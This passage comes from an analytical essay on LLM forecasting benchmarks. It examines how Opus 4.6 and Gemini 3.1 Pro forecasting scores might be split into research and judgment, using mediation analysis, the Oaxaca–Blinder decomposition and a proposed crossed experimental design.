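|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dossiers, longer prompt | 0.138 to 0.129 | 0.002 to 0.016 |
| Short prompt to longer prompt | Dossiers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 to 0.129 | 0.006 to 0.018 |
| Opus 4.6 to Gemini 3.1 Pro | Dossiers, short prompt | 0.153 to 0.141 | Not given |
| Short prompt to longer prompt | Opus 4.6 doing its own research | 0.131 to 0.131 | Not given |

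The upgrade from Gemini 3.0 to 3.1 is the paper's strongest evidence that models can differ in judgment. With the same dossiers and prompt, the newer model had a gain of 0.009, and the interval excludes zero. Liptay and colleagues attribute the gain to the newer model's greater general intelligence. A better prompt improved Gemini's forecasts at least as much as the upgrade did.

When Opus did its own research, its score with the longer prompt was the same to three decimal places. Perhaps Opus already did most of what the prompt advised, or perhaps the advice helps less when a model has just spent ten rounds on a question. Testing Opus on the dossiers with the longer prompt would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. If Opus gained as much as Gemini did, it would score 0.141 and Gemini would keep its lead of 0.012. Opus would have to gain twice as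 much to draw level. If it gained nothing, as when it did its own research, Gemini's lead would double to 0.024. So the size of Gemini's advantage in judgment, and possibly its existence, depends on which instructions the two models get.

The paper also does not report the other three agents' scores with the longer prompt when they did their own research. Liptay and colleagues write that Opus is the best agent "under both simple and elaborate agent prompts", but they showed this only for the simple prompt. With that prompt, Gemini's agent trailed Opus by 0.012, and a gain like the one it made on the dossiers would have brought it level.

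### Who gathered the dossiers

Liptay and colleagues describe the dossiers as the research summaries from the earlier study. Bosse and colleagues had two full sets of these summaries, one by GPT-5 and one by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The four models almost certainly read GPT-5's set in April, though neither paper states which set they used. The 0.129 forecast reused the GPT-5 summaries behind Gemini 3 Pro's original forecast, and Liptay and colleagues present the 0.129 and 0.141 forecasts as having the same research and different prompts. That would be wrong if the four-model test had used Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries.

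FutureSearch describes the summaries as compiled with the earlier study's "methodology", which could mean that someone made new ones. The paper, which is the better source, refers to the earlier study's summaries themselves.

The research reports in FutureSearch's released dataset cover the same questions as these dossiers but appear to be separate research, because FutureSearch's own agent wrote them from stored pages, whereas the summaries in the earlier study came from the live web. Repeating the April test with the released reports would therefore give the models different evidence, and the scores may differ.

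If GPT-5 gathered the evidence, none of the four judging models read its own notes, although some did in the earlier study. GPT-5.4 might still have benefited from notes by an older model in its family, but its score got slightly worse with them.

GPT-5 did this research at its low reasoning setting, where it scored 0.496 on the Deep Research Bench leaderboard. Opus 4.6 scored 0.553 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.478. If those scores carry over to forecasting, GPT-5's notes were worse than Opus's own research and about as good as Gemini's, or slightly better. This fits the changes in both models' Brier scores, but it fits GPT-5.4's less well. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.351 at low reasoning, the only setting listed for it, so GPT-5's notes should have helped it. However, it forecast at high reasoning in April, and it may search much better at that setting.

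### Whether the evidence came from the same days

A fair comparison between the conditions also needs evidence of the same age. GPT-5's research dates from October 21–27, 2025. Wildman and colleagues stored the pages for the original *Bench to the Future* when the questions were written. The second edition must have collected at least some pages later, because its questions date from the start of October and the Opus agent's record on the Nigerian strike includes news from October 20 and 21. Liptay and colleagues give no collection dates, though the released dataset lists a research window for each question.

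The two bodies of evidence are therefore close in age, but they may differ by several days on some questions. That difference could matter on the strike question, because the union decided on October 22 to suspend its strike. A dossier from October 21 would have missed that decision, but one from October 23 could have included it, giving a model much less reason to answer 72%.

GPT-5 also had the advantage of being able to open any page on the live web, while the April agents could open only pages in the store. Fresher news and wider access would both make the dossiers more useful, so they cannot explain why Opus did worse with them, unless some dossiers were older than the stored pages. With dossiers from the same days and the same pages, Opus might have done even worse, and Gemini might not have improved at all.

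### No repeat with newer models

FutureSearch has not published a repeat of the four-model comparison with later models. Most of them can't be tested on the same questions, because their training data may include the outcomes. Liptay and colleagues concluded in an earlier draft of the paper that Claude Opus 4.7 "cannot be evaluated on BTF-2".

The successor, Bench to the Future 3, has 2,386 questions from late April and May 2026. On FutureSearch's leaderboard for it, which covers tests from June to August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.135 at its low setting. These scores combine yes-or-no and numerical questions, so they aren't comparable with the April scores. According to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, every competitor on the board is a research agent, so there is no second ranking based on shared evidence. The board also has no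 Gemini model, so it can't show whether Anthropic's lead over Google in the own-research condition has lasted.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting accuracy scales with research*, an article about the newer benchmark, comes closest to an update. It reports that several leading models, given the same fixed set of findings, "produce similarly well-calibrated forecasts", and concludes that "the research is the difference" between agents. This is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier view that Gemini has clearly better judgment than Opus, unless newer models have closed the gap. But the article gives no scores for the comparison, and similar calibration doesn't imply similar accuracy. In the April test, when the four agents did their own research, the Grok agent had the best calibration but the worst Brier score.

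## What the scores identify and what they leave open

The April experiment shows that the ranking of Opus and Gemini changes with the condition. It doesn't show how much of Opus's lead in the own-research condition came from research and how much from judgment. To work that out, a reader would also need each model's score when forecasting from the other's evidence, which Liptay and colleagues did not report.

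### The empty cells

S(j, e) is the Brier score of model j when it judges from evidence e. When the models do their own research, the experiment gives S(Opus, Opus's evidence) and S(Gemini, Gemini's evidence). The shared dossiers add a score for each model on the same evidence.

| Judging model | Opus's evidence | Gemini's evidence | Shared dossiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | not reported | 0.153 |
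| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 0.143 | 0.141 |

Opus's lead is Gemini's score minus Opus's, so a positive number favors Opus:

Own research: 0.143 − 0.131 = 0.012

Shared dossiers: 0.141 − 0.153 = −0.012

Change in the lead: 0.012 − (−0.012) = 0.024

If the change is larger than chance would produce, readers can't use a leaderboard of research agents to predict which of these two models will forecast better from a finished file of notes.

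It is tempting to treat the 0.024 as the size of Opus's advantage in research, and there is an argument for doing so. Suppose every score is the sum of one number for the judging model and one for the evidence:

S(j, e) = a(j) + b(e)

Both models read the same dossiers, so b cancels and the difference in judgment is −0.012, in Gemini's favor. This difference must then be the same on any other evidence. Opus still led by 0.012 when the models did their own research, so its evidence must have been better by 0.024. The two empty cells would be 0.119 for Gemini on Opus's evidence and 0.155 for Opus on Gemini's. FutureSearch also credits Opus with better research and Gemini with better judgment.

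The argument assumes that Gemini would have the same advantage in judgment on any evidence, including evidence that Opus chose. Without that assumption, the 0.024 has two parts. Let O and G stand for the two models and for the evidence each gathers, and D for the dossiers. Adding and subtracting the missing score S(G, O) gives:

0.024 = [S(G, G) − S(G, O)] + {[S(G, O) − S(O, O)] − [S(G, D) − S(O, D)]}

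The part in the first square brackets is the improvement Gemini would make by switching from its own evidence to Opus's, which is a difference in research. The part in curly brackets is how much Opus's lead in judgment differs between Opus's own evidence and the dossiers. Liptay and colleagues' scores determine the sum of the two parts but not either part alone.

### Two invented cases

The following scores for the empty cells are invented. Both cases fit the four observed scores exactly, and so would any other pair of numbers, because none of the observed scores involves a swap.

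| | Case A (invented) | Case B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Opus's evidence | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| Opus on Gemini's evidence | 0.154 | 0.142 |
| Research, if the evidence changes first | 0.023 | −0.001 |
| Judgment, if the evidence changes first | −0.011 | 0.013 |
| Research, if the judging model changes first | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Judgment, if the judging model changes first | −0.011 | 0.001 |

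Opus's lead over Gemini can be split into research and judgment by changing the evidence and the judging model one at a time. Gemini working alone scores 0.143, and Opus working alone scores 0.131. In case A, giving Gemini the evidence that Opus gathered improves the score to 0.120, and replacing Gemini with Opus as the judging model then worsens it to 0.131. Research therefore adds 0.023 to Opus's lead, and judgment subtracts 0.011. Changing the judging model first gives the same split, because the score worsens to 0.154 and then improves to 0.131 with Opus's evidence. Case A is close to what the simple sum predicts, and FutureSearch's reading is right in this case.

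In case B, whether the lead is credited to research or to judgment depends on which is changed first, and neither order is wrong. If the evidence changes first, the score goes from 0.143 to 0.144, then to 0.131 when the judging model changes, so judgment accounts for the whole lead. If the judging model changes first, the score goes from 0.143 to 0.142, then to 0.131 when the evidence changes, so research accounts for nearly all of it.

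In Case B, Opus's evidence is valuable mainly to Opus. For instance, Opus might collect procedural details that it can use but Gemini ignores. Opus would also be the better judge of both models' evidence, by 0.013 and 0.001, and the worse judge only of the dossiers. Gemini's advantage in judgment would then apply only to GPT-5's notes, not to evidence that Opus or Gemini collected.

Nobody has measured how likely a case like B is for these two models, but results elsewhere suggest that the effect of a change can depend heavily on the model. On Bench to the Future 3, FutureSearch switched models from its own agent software to their developers' software, keeping the prompts and questions the same. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at high effort and got worse by 0.007 at maximum effort. FutureSearch notes that if it had tested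 only GPT-5.5, it would have concluded that the developers' software was better for every model. This test changed the agent software rather than the evidence directly, though the software affects what evidence an agent finds.

A closer parallel comes from *RAP* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents search a stored collection of 356,357 scientific papers. One task asks which research topics became more or less prominent over the past half-year, and another asks the same about the next half-year. For four models, Wu and colleagues took the search history from the task about the past, attached it to the question about the future and had the model redo only its final answer. Forecasts became less accurate for GPT-6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but more accurate for gpt-oss-120b, at least on the questions where all its answers were in a valid form. Wu and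 colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how each model uses the history. That may be so, but each model received its own history from the other task, so both the models and the histories differed.

### Mediation analysis

Statisticians have met this problem in medicine, where a treatment can affect patients both directly and by changing something else that affects them. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The aspirin is called a "mediator" because it lies between the cause and the outcome. When a researcher swaps one forecasting agent for another, the mediator is the evidence.

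The controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the treatment from x* to x while holding the mediator at a chosen level z:

CDE(z) = E[Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)]

Y is the outcome and E is the average. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to a paper Robins published in 1986. With Opus as x*, Gemini as x and the dossiers as z, the quantity is S(G, D) − S(O, D), or −0.012, which is what the shared-evidence test measures.

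A controlled direct effect can depend on the level at which the researcher holds the mediator. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no effect on this patient if aspirin is held at zero, but it has one if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Likewise, a different set of dossiers could change the gap between Opus and Gemini, or put Opus ahead.

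To explain a lead that arose when each model used its own evidence, the more relevant quantities are what Pearl calls natural effects. The natural direct effect changes the treatment but keeps the mediator where it would have been without the change. The natural indirect effect does the reverse. With Z(x) for the value the mediator takes under treatment x:

NDE = E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

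NIE = E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*, Z(x*))]

For the two forecasters, the natural direct effect is S(G, O) − S(O, O) and the natural indirect effect is S(O, G) − S(O, O), so calculating either one requires a score from one of the empty cells.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not reliably make up for the missing scores. Here it gives 0.012 − (−0.012) = 0.024 again, but *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) warns that this difference generally isn't the indirect effect unless the treatment and the mediator don't interact. Pearl explains that the indirect effect has no controlled version because a researcher can block the indirect path by holding the mediator fixed, but there is no variable to hold fixed that would block the direct path. In forecasting, a shared dossier removes differences in research, but no comparable step removes judgment,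 because some model always has to turn the evidence into a probability.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, a doctor has to treat the patient, and can then no longer observe that patient as untreated. Language models avoid this problem because a researcher can save the evidence Opus found and give a copy to Gemini with the same question and date, and neither model retains information from an earlier attempt.

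### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Economists run into the same ambiguity when they ask why two groups earn different wages. Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each published a method for this in 1973. It divides the gap into a part due to what the groups have, such as schooling, and a part due to what each group earns for it. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, presents a version with a third part, the interaction. For one characteristic, with group averages x̄ and pay rates β, and leaving out differences in the groups' starting pay, it is:

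Ȳ(A) − Ȳ(B) = [x̄(A) − x̄(B)] β(B) + x̄(B) [β(A) − β(B)] + [x̄(A) − x̄(B)] [β(A) − β(B)]

Suppose group A averages 14 years of school and earns $2.00 an hour for each year, while group B averages 12 years and earns $1.50 for each. A then earns $28 an hour and B earns $18. Of the $10 gap, $3 comes from A's two extra years at B's rate, and $6 comes from A's higher rate over B's 12 years. The last $1 arises because A has both the extra years and the higher rate, so it can't be assigned to either cause alone.

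Evidence takes the place of schooling in the forecasting version, and the judging model takes the place of the pay rate:

S(G, G) − S(O, O) = [S(O, G) − S(O, O)] + [S(G, O) − S(O, O)] + [S(G, G) − S(G, O) − S(O, G) + S(O, O)]

In case A, the three parts are 0.023 for research, −0.011 for judgment and 0 for the interaction. In case B, they are 0.011, 0.013 and −0.012. The original two-part method has no separate term for the interaction, so it assigns the interaction to one factor or the other depending on the order of the calculation, as *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) points out. In case B, research therefore contributes either 0.011 or −0.001.

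The choice matters with real data too. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) examines problems such as explaining why two hospitals have different death rates, when either the patients or the care could be responsible. It reports real and simulated datasets in which changing the reference group substantively changed the conclusion.

Some economists use an average of the two groups' pay rates as the reference, one of several weightings listed in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026). Averaging the two orders in case B would give 0.005 for research and 0.007 for judgment, which add up to the lead of 0.012. But these numbers would mislead a developer who wants to give Opus's research to Gemini, because in case B that research doesn't improve Gemini's score.

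### A crossed design

To fill the table, every judging model has to forecast from every gathering model's evidence. Each of the four models from April would research every question in the frozen corpus and write a dossier without a probability. Each model would then forecast from each of the four dossiers, with the same prompt and no tools.

| Judging model | Opus's dossier | Gemini's dossier | GPT-5.4's dossier | Grok's dossier |
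|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | own | swapped | swapped | swapped |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | swapped | own | swapped | swapped |
| GPT-5.4 | swapped | swapped | own | swapped |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | swapped | swapped | swapped | own |

The scores in a column show how well different models judge the same evidence, and those in a row show how well the same model forecasts from each of four models' research. If the gaps between models are about the same in every column, the interaction between research and judgment is small, and each can be summarized by a single number.

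The "own" cells need new forecasts too. Opus scored 0.131 when it gave its probability at the end of its search, with the pages it had read still in its context. Comparing that score with Gemini's from a written dossier would mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of forecasting from a dossier instead of right after a search.

Each question takes four research runs and sixteen readings, so all 1,417 questions take 5,668 runs and 22,672 readings. At the average costs Liptay and colleagues give for the four agents, the research would cost $1.23 per question, or about $1,740 in total. One reading should cost much less than one agent run, because an agent processes 80,000 to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) per question and a 2,000-word dossier is about 3,000 tokens. FutureSearch puts the cost of the newest models at maximum effort above $3 per forecast, so researching the same questions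 with four of them would cost at least $17,000.

One dossier per question from each model may not be enough, because an agent's research varies from run to run. On the Brazilian bill, one Opus run missed the climate summit and another found it. If an experimenter kept only the first run, every model judging from that dossier would lack the information about the summit. Three dossiers from each model would take twelve research runs and 48 readings per question, and the research would cost about $5,200 at April's prices.

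More dossiers reduce only part of the uncertainty. If a comparison's true value varies between questions with variance V, and the luck of a single search adds variance L, the average over N questions with r dossiers each has variance:

(V + L/r) / N

Doubling the number of questions halves both terms, while doubling the number of dossiers halves only the second, so an experimenter who can add either should usually add questions first. The Bench to the Future 2 question set is fixed, so extra dossiers are the main option there. Extra dossiers also show how much two dossiers by the same model differ, which is the natural baseline for judging a difference between two models' dossiers.

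*PANINI-DR* (2026) includes something like one row of such a table, for question answering instead of forecasting. It gave the saved evidence from four research systems to one reader, gpt-oss-120b, with no further searching. Evidence from the PANINI-DR system led to the best answers on all three question sets, under two prompts. The systems supplied different amounts of evidence, which may account for some of the difference. Because the test used only one reader, it can't show whether the four systems would rank the same way with another model.

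### How precise the answers would be

The natural way to compute the uncertainty is a paired bootstrap, which resamples per-question differences instead of separate scores. For the change in Opus's lead, writing s for the squared error on one question, the quantity to resample is:

c = [s(G, G) − s(O, O)] − [s(G, D) − s(O, D)]

The interval covers the middle 95% of the resampled averages. Resampling keeps the four squared errors for each question together, so the effect of a question that was hard for every forecaster largely cancels out.

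Comparing two models on the same questions can reveal a difference between them even when their separate intervals overlap. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, the intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 overlap, but Gemini 3 Pro scored better every time the team resampled the questions.

Luck in the outcomes still affects paired comparisons. If one model forecasts 60% and another 40%, the first scores 0.2 better when the event happens and 0.2 worse when it doesn't. If the true probability is 50%, the two forecasts are equally good, but one will still score much better. The published interval for Opus's own-research lead, 0.002 to 0.021, implies that the lead on individual questions has a standard deviation of about 0.18, or 15 times the average lead.

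The paper gives no interval for Gemini's lead on the dossiers, but one can be estimated roughly from its other intervals. Compared with Gemini's forecast from the longer prompt, Opus was worse by 0.024, give or take 0.009, and Gemini with the short prompt was worse by 0.012, give or take 0.006. Gemini's lead over Opus is the difference, 0.012. If the two errors are unrelated, the margin on that lead is √(0.009² + 0.006²), or about 0.011, which gives an interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.023. The true interval is probably narrower, because both comparisons use the same longer-prompt forecast and their errors should tend to move together. Gemini's lead is therefore probably significant, although the wider interval barely excludes zero.

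The change of 0.024 is a difference between two leads, and each brings its own luck. If the leads have margins m and n, and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the margin of the difference is:

√(m² + n² − 2ρmn)

If the errors in the two leads are uncorrelated, their margins of 0.0095 and 0.011 combine to a margin of about 0.0145 for the change in the gap, giving an interval from about 0.01 to 0.04. The combined margin would be narrower than both only if the correlation were above roughly one half, which is possible if Opus and Gemini disagree in similar ways on the same questions whether or not they can search. Even with a perfect negative correlation, the least favorable case, the margin would be 0.0205 and the interval would stay above zero. The evidence that the condition changes the gap is therefore stronger than the evidence for either lead.

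The crossed design would easily distinguish case A from case B, because Gemini's score on Opus's evidence is 0.011 better than Opus's in case A and 0.013 worse in case B, and the margin for that comparison should again be about 0.011. The interaction is harder to measure because it is the difference between two such comparisons. Its margin would be about 0.016 if their errors were unrelated, which is too wide to distinguish case B's interaction of −0.012 from zero. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction that large would require nearly 5,000 questions with one dossier from each model, or fewer if the errors were positively correlated.

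Smaller benchmarks are unlikely to settle such questions. On the 287 questions used by Wang and colleagues, the margin for a lead like Opus's would be about 0.021. They tested eight models with a news archive, with screened web search and with both. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 0.183 with the archive alone and 0.176 with both sources, a difference that would matter to anyone choosing a forecaster. But a paired bootstrap could not distinguish using both sources from using either one alone for any of the eight models.

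The margin of error also depends on how similar the two systems' forecasts are. FutureSearch reports a margin of only about 0.003 for its system's lead of 0.010 over Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,810 questions. Luck affects the difference in scores less when two systems usually give similar probabilities than when they often disagree, so an experimenter can't estimate the number of questions needed from the expected lead alone.

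### When one model researches and another forecasts

The empty cells matter when deciding whether to combine models. A developer who believes that Opus researches better and Gemini judges better might have Opus gather the evidence and Gemini make the forecast. The score of that system is S(Gemini, Opus's evidence). In case A it would be 0.120, which is 0.011 better than Opus alone. In case B it would be 0.144, which is worse than either model alone.

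Liptay and colleagues' stronger forecaster scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions, at $1.68 per forecast. In case A, a handoff from Opus to Gemini might come close to that score for well under half the price. The simple average of the four agents' probabilities scored 0.125 on the same questions. Averaging costs more than a handoff because all four agents have to do research, but its benefit is known, unlike the handoff's.

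No published forecasting study appears to have tested handoffs in both directions between any two models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Handoffs in one direction are common. Bosse and colleagues gave GPT-5's notes to Gemini 3 Pro, but their results can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro would have done better with its own research. The best single-model score in the April paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.129 with the longer prompt, also came from a handoff. It beat the Opus agent's score by only 0.002, which is far too little to show that the handoff was the better system.

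Some forecasting systems separate research from forecasting. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes one that predicts whether company mergers will go through. Several research agents write reports, which the system combines into a context of about 8,300 tokens for a forecasting model, which may be GPT-5 or a specially trained model. That model forecasts five times, and the system takes the median.

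Mantic, a company that competes in forecasting tournaments, also separates research from judgment. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, its March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, explains that its research agents write up their findings in a prompt for a second model, which makes the forecast. Because Mantic stores these prompts, it could train a forecasting model on about 10,000 resolved questions without repeating any research. It trained gpt-oss-120b, rewarding it for better Brier scores, and tested it on questions from a Metaculus tournament. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

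The same kind of training added only about 3 points, instead of 7, when the model had neither Mantic's research nor its tools for building a forecast. The benefit of better judgment may therefore depend on the evidence, as it does in case B, although the missing tools could also explain the difference. Mantic used the same model for all the research, so its results fill only one column of the table.

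A developer also has to decide what the first model passes to the second. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a study of agents that take over another model's work, compares three formats: the full history, the history without the first model's reasoning, and a summary. The full history exposes the second model to the first one's patterns of reasoning. Removing the reasoning reduces that influence but can remove useful material, such as intermediate results and notes on what a page contained. If Gemini did badly with a full record of Opus's search, it might still do well with a summary, so the score in each empty cell could differ by format.

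The crossed table applies only to systems where research ends before the second model starts. If Gemini could request more searches, the evidence would depend on its requests, and stored dossiers would not represent that evidence. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured this problem for agents that switch models partway through a task. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the original run in about three-quarters of cases. An evaluator who replayed the stored run would have judged 92% to 97% of the later decisions in situations that never arose.

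## What else is lost when a model cannot search

When Liptay and colleagues took away the search tools, the models also lost most of the steps between a first query and a final answer. Each model made a single call per question, instead of up to ten rounds using 80,000 to 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 0.022 worse with the dossiers, which Liptay and colleagues attributed to information the dossiers lacked. But a model that forecasts badly in one pass would have scored worse even with dossiers as good as its own research.

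### Ten rounds against one call

The token counts exaggerate the difference. An agent of this kind usually rereads its earlier steps in every round, so the total probably counts the same page several times. A model can also think at length within one call, and the paper doesn't report how many tokens the models spent on the dossiers.

Even so, a model that forecasts in a single call can't check a claim it doubts. An agent can look for a second source for a surprising claim, and its search record also shows which searches found nothing. On the Nigerian strike, the Opus agent searched for a decision from the union's October 21 meeting and found only that the meeting was due, which suggested that the union had not decided yet. If a dossier mentions no decision, its reader can't tell whether the researcher looked for one.

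A replay would separate the loss of evidence from the loss of rounds. The experimenter saves everything the Opus agent read on each question and gives it back to Opus in one call without tools. If R is the Brier score of that replay, Opus's loss divides into two parts:

0.153 − 0.131 = (0.153 − R) + (R − 0.131)

The first part is the accuracy lost by reading the shared dossier instead of Opus's own evidence, and the second is the accuracy lost by having one call instead of ten rounds. If R were 0.131, the dossiers would explain the whole loss. If it were 0.150, the missing rounds would explain nearly all of it, and Opus's research would be barely better than the dossiers. Another version of the replay would let Opus work through its saved evidence over several calls, taking notes but not searching.

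| Test of Opus 4.6 | Evidence | Reasoning | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research | Its own | Up to ten rounds | 0.131 |
| Replay | Its own | One call | Not reported |
| Replay with note-taking | Its own | Several calls, no search | Not reported |
| Shared dossier | Another model's | One call | 0.153 |

The experimenter has to decide whether the replay includes the agent's notes. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a question-answering method that leaves them out. When the agent stops searching, a separate call to the same model answers from only the question and the retrieved text, so mistakes in the notes can't directly affect the answer. A replay like this could even be more accurate than the original run. If the notes are included, the model starts from conclusions it has already drawn, and the replay tests less of its judgment.

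Matching the amount of reasoning is harder. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which presents replayable environments for forecasting agents, raises the output limit to 65,536 tokens for runs without tools, because the model has to produce the whole forecast in one call. The higher limit keeps the model's output from being cut off, but it doesn't make the model reason for as long as an agent with a budget of 120 rounds.

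It is not clear how much extra thinking helps. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) lowered the thinking budget of a Gemini 3.1 Pro forecaster from high to medium and found no significant change. GPT-5.4 seems more sensitive. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested agents on 90 Polymarket questions. At low reasoning effort, an ordinary GPT-5.4 search agent became markedly less accurate, while an agent that broke each forecast into set steps lost relatively little accuracy. The effort setting can also change how an agent searches, so poorer judgment may not be the only reason for the drop.

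The way a model reads can matter more than how long it thinks. *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026) compares search agents that read their evidence in one batch with agents that take notes as they go. On a task that combined two subject areas, note-taking raised DeepSeek V4's accuracy from 67.2% to 90.5%. It made little difference for a GPT model, which scored 87.3% with note-taking and 89.5% with batch reading.

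A difference like that could determine the result of a shared-evidence test. If Opus needed to take notes as it read and Gemini didn't, Gemini could lead on the dossiers without being better at weighing evidence. The longer prompt in the April paper, which included a checklist, may have replaced some of the missing steps. That could explain why the prompt helped Gemini on the dossiers but didn't help Opus after its own research.

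### How judgment steers the search

An agent chooses its next query based on its judgment of what will decide the question. The two case studies in the April paper show how a mistaken judgment limits what the agent finds.

On the Brazilian bill, the first Opus run focused on parliamentary procedure. Of its 17 queries, 14 contained "plenário", the Portuguese word for the full chamber, and several were nearly identical. The searches showed that the bill had repeatedly been on the agenda without a vote and that industry groups had called the text a "legislative monster" on September 11. The run never looked into why the government would want a stalled bill passed at that point. The house voted 12 days before the COP30 climate summit opened in Brazil, and a group of environmentally minded legislators had already listed the bill among those to pass before the summit.

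Missing the summit was a research failure, because choosing queries is part of research. But the failure began with a misjudgment about what kind of event the vote would be, and another 17 queries about the agenda would not have corrected it. The agent also made a plainer error of judgment. It found that government, opposition and industry had reached an agreement on September 24, but its final answer still counted the complaints from two weeks earlier as a major obstacle.

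The second run found the summit, but the forecast rose only from 30% to 35%, which cut the squared error from 0.490 to about 0.423. Finding the missing fact closed only about a sixth of the gap to the stronger forecaster. Even this improvement may be chance, because when Liptay and colleagues ran the agent repeatedly on 200 difficult questions, its probabilities for the same question had an average standard deviation of 8 points.

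If an experimenter used the first run's notes as a shared dossier, the dossier would not mention the summit. A judging model might still have learned from its training data that Brazil was the host, because the choice was public long before October 2025. The model would then score better because of a fact that the research had missed, and the experimenter would attribute the improvement to judgment.

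In the strike forecast, which failed mainly on judgment, two forecasters read the same fact in opposite ways. The Nigeria Labour Congress, the country's main union federation, had given the government four weeks to meet the lecturers' demands. The Opus agent listed this as pressure toward a strike. The stronger forecaster thought it gave both sides a face-saving reason to wait.

Liptay and colleagues place the most emphasis on a hedge that the agent noted and then ignored. The union's president had said members would meet "to decide when to begin an indefinite and comprehensive strike action", which the paper takes to mean that the union had not yet committed to striking. Read literally, though, the statement leaves open only when the strike would start, so ignoring it was a less obvious mistake than the paper suggests.

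The agent's queries were also one-sided. Seven of the ten contained the word "indefinite", and the agent never searched for news of a suspension or a settlement. It didn't search for earlier years either, although its final answer relied on the claim that recent warning strikes had mostly led to indefinite ones. It must have taken that claim from memory or from a passing mention in the news. A search for what the union did after past warning strikes might have turned up the grace period that the stronger forecaster knew about. The agent's expectation of a strike thus affected both what it searched for and how it read the results.

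These cases can't show how often each kind of failure occurs. Human experts reviewed 130 of the agent's worst forecasts and found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24. Liptay and colleagues then ran the agent again and kept only the cases where it repeated the error. That filter removes mistakes caused by one unlucky search, which are the clearest research failures.

### Predicting what researchers will work on

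RAP, the literature benchmark by Wu and colleagues, allows a more exact comparison because a program can calculate what an agent's retrieved papers imply. The benchmark covers 54 fields of AI research, such as speech recognition. Language models sorted the papers in each field into narrower directions. A direction's share is its fraction of the field's classified papers over six months, and a paper in two directions counts half toward each.

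A "Trend" question asks whether one direction's share rises or falls from one half-year to the next. A "Comparison" question offers up to three directions and asks which gains the most. Each question comes in two versions about the same change. In the "State" version, the agent can search papers from both half-years and has to recognize a change that has already happened. In the "Forecast" version, the searchable papers end six months earlier, and the agent has to predict the change. There are 2,160 questions over five dates. An agent can make up to 20 keyword searches, each returning at most eight titles and abstracts.

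Wu and colleagues tested 11 models with and without search. As a control, they also had GPT-6 Sol give a single answer based on a fixed search. They wrote 20 queries in advance using the names of the field and its directions, spread them over the relevant half-years, and gave Sol all the results at once. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

| GPT-6 Sol | Past trend | Past comparison | Future trend | Future comparison |
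|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| No search | 52.3 | 39.6 | 53.1 | 37.9 |
| Fixed search, one answer | 69.8 | 58.4 | 51.5 | 33.3 |
| Own search | 72.6 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 34.7 |

On past trends, Sol gained 20.3 points from doing its own searches and 17.5 from the fixed search, so it kept about six-sevenths of the benefit without choosing any queries or searching in several rounds. On past comparisons, the fixed search did slightly better than Sol's own searches. Giving up the rounds therefore made little difference here, but the right queries were easy to write in advance because the question itself includes the directions and the dates. A list of queries written this way would not have led to the climate summit.

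Search did not improve the forecasts of Sol or most of the other models. When Wu and colleagues shuffled each question's five answers among its five dates, the accuracy of Sol's future comparisons even rose slightly, from 34.7% to 37.3%. Sol's forecasts changed from one date to the next, but they did not predict when a shift would come.

To separate research from judgment, Wu and colleagues took the papers still in each agent's context at the end of a State run, calculated each direction's share of them, and derived the answer those shares implied. The percentages below show how often this answer and the model's own answer were each correct.

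| Question and source of the answer | GPT-6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, calculated from the papers | 77.0 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 66.5 |
| Trend, model's own answer | 72.6 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Comparison, calculated from the papers | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.7 | 46.1 |
| Comparison, model's own answer | 57.0 | 50.7 | 52.7 | 42.5 |

By this measure, Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek collected almost equally good evidence. Sol's answers on trends were 9 points more accurate than Qwen's, but the papers it found were only 0.8 points more informative, so most of its lead came from judgment. gpt-oss was weaker at research as well, retrieving about 31 different papers per trend question, compared with 74 for Sol.

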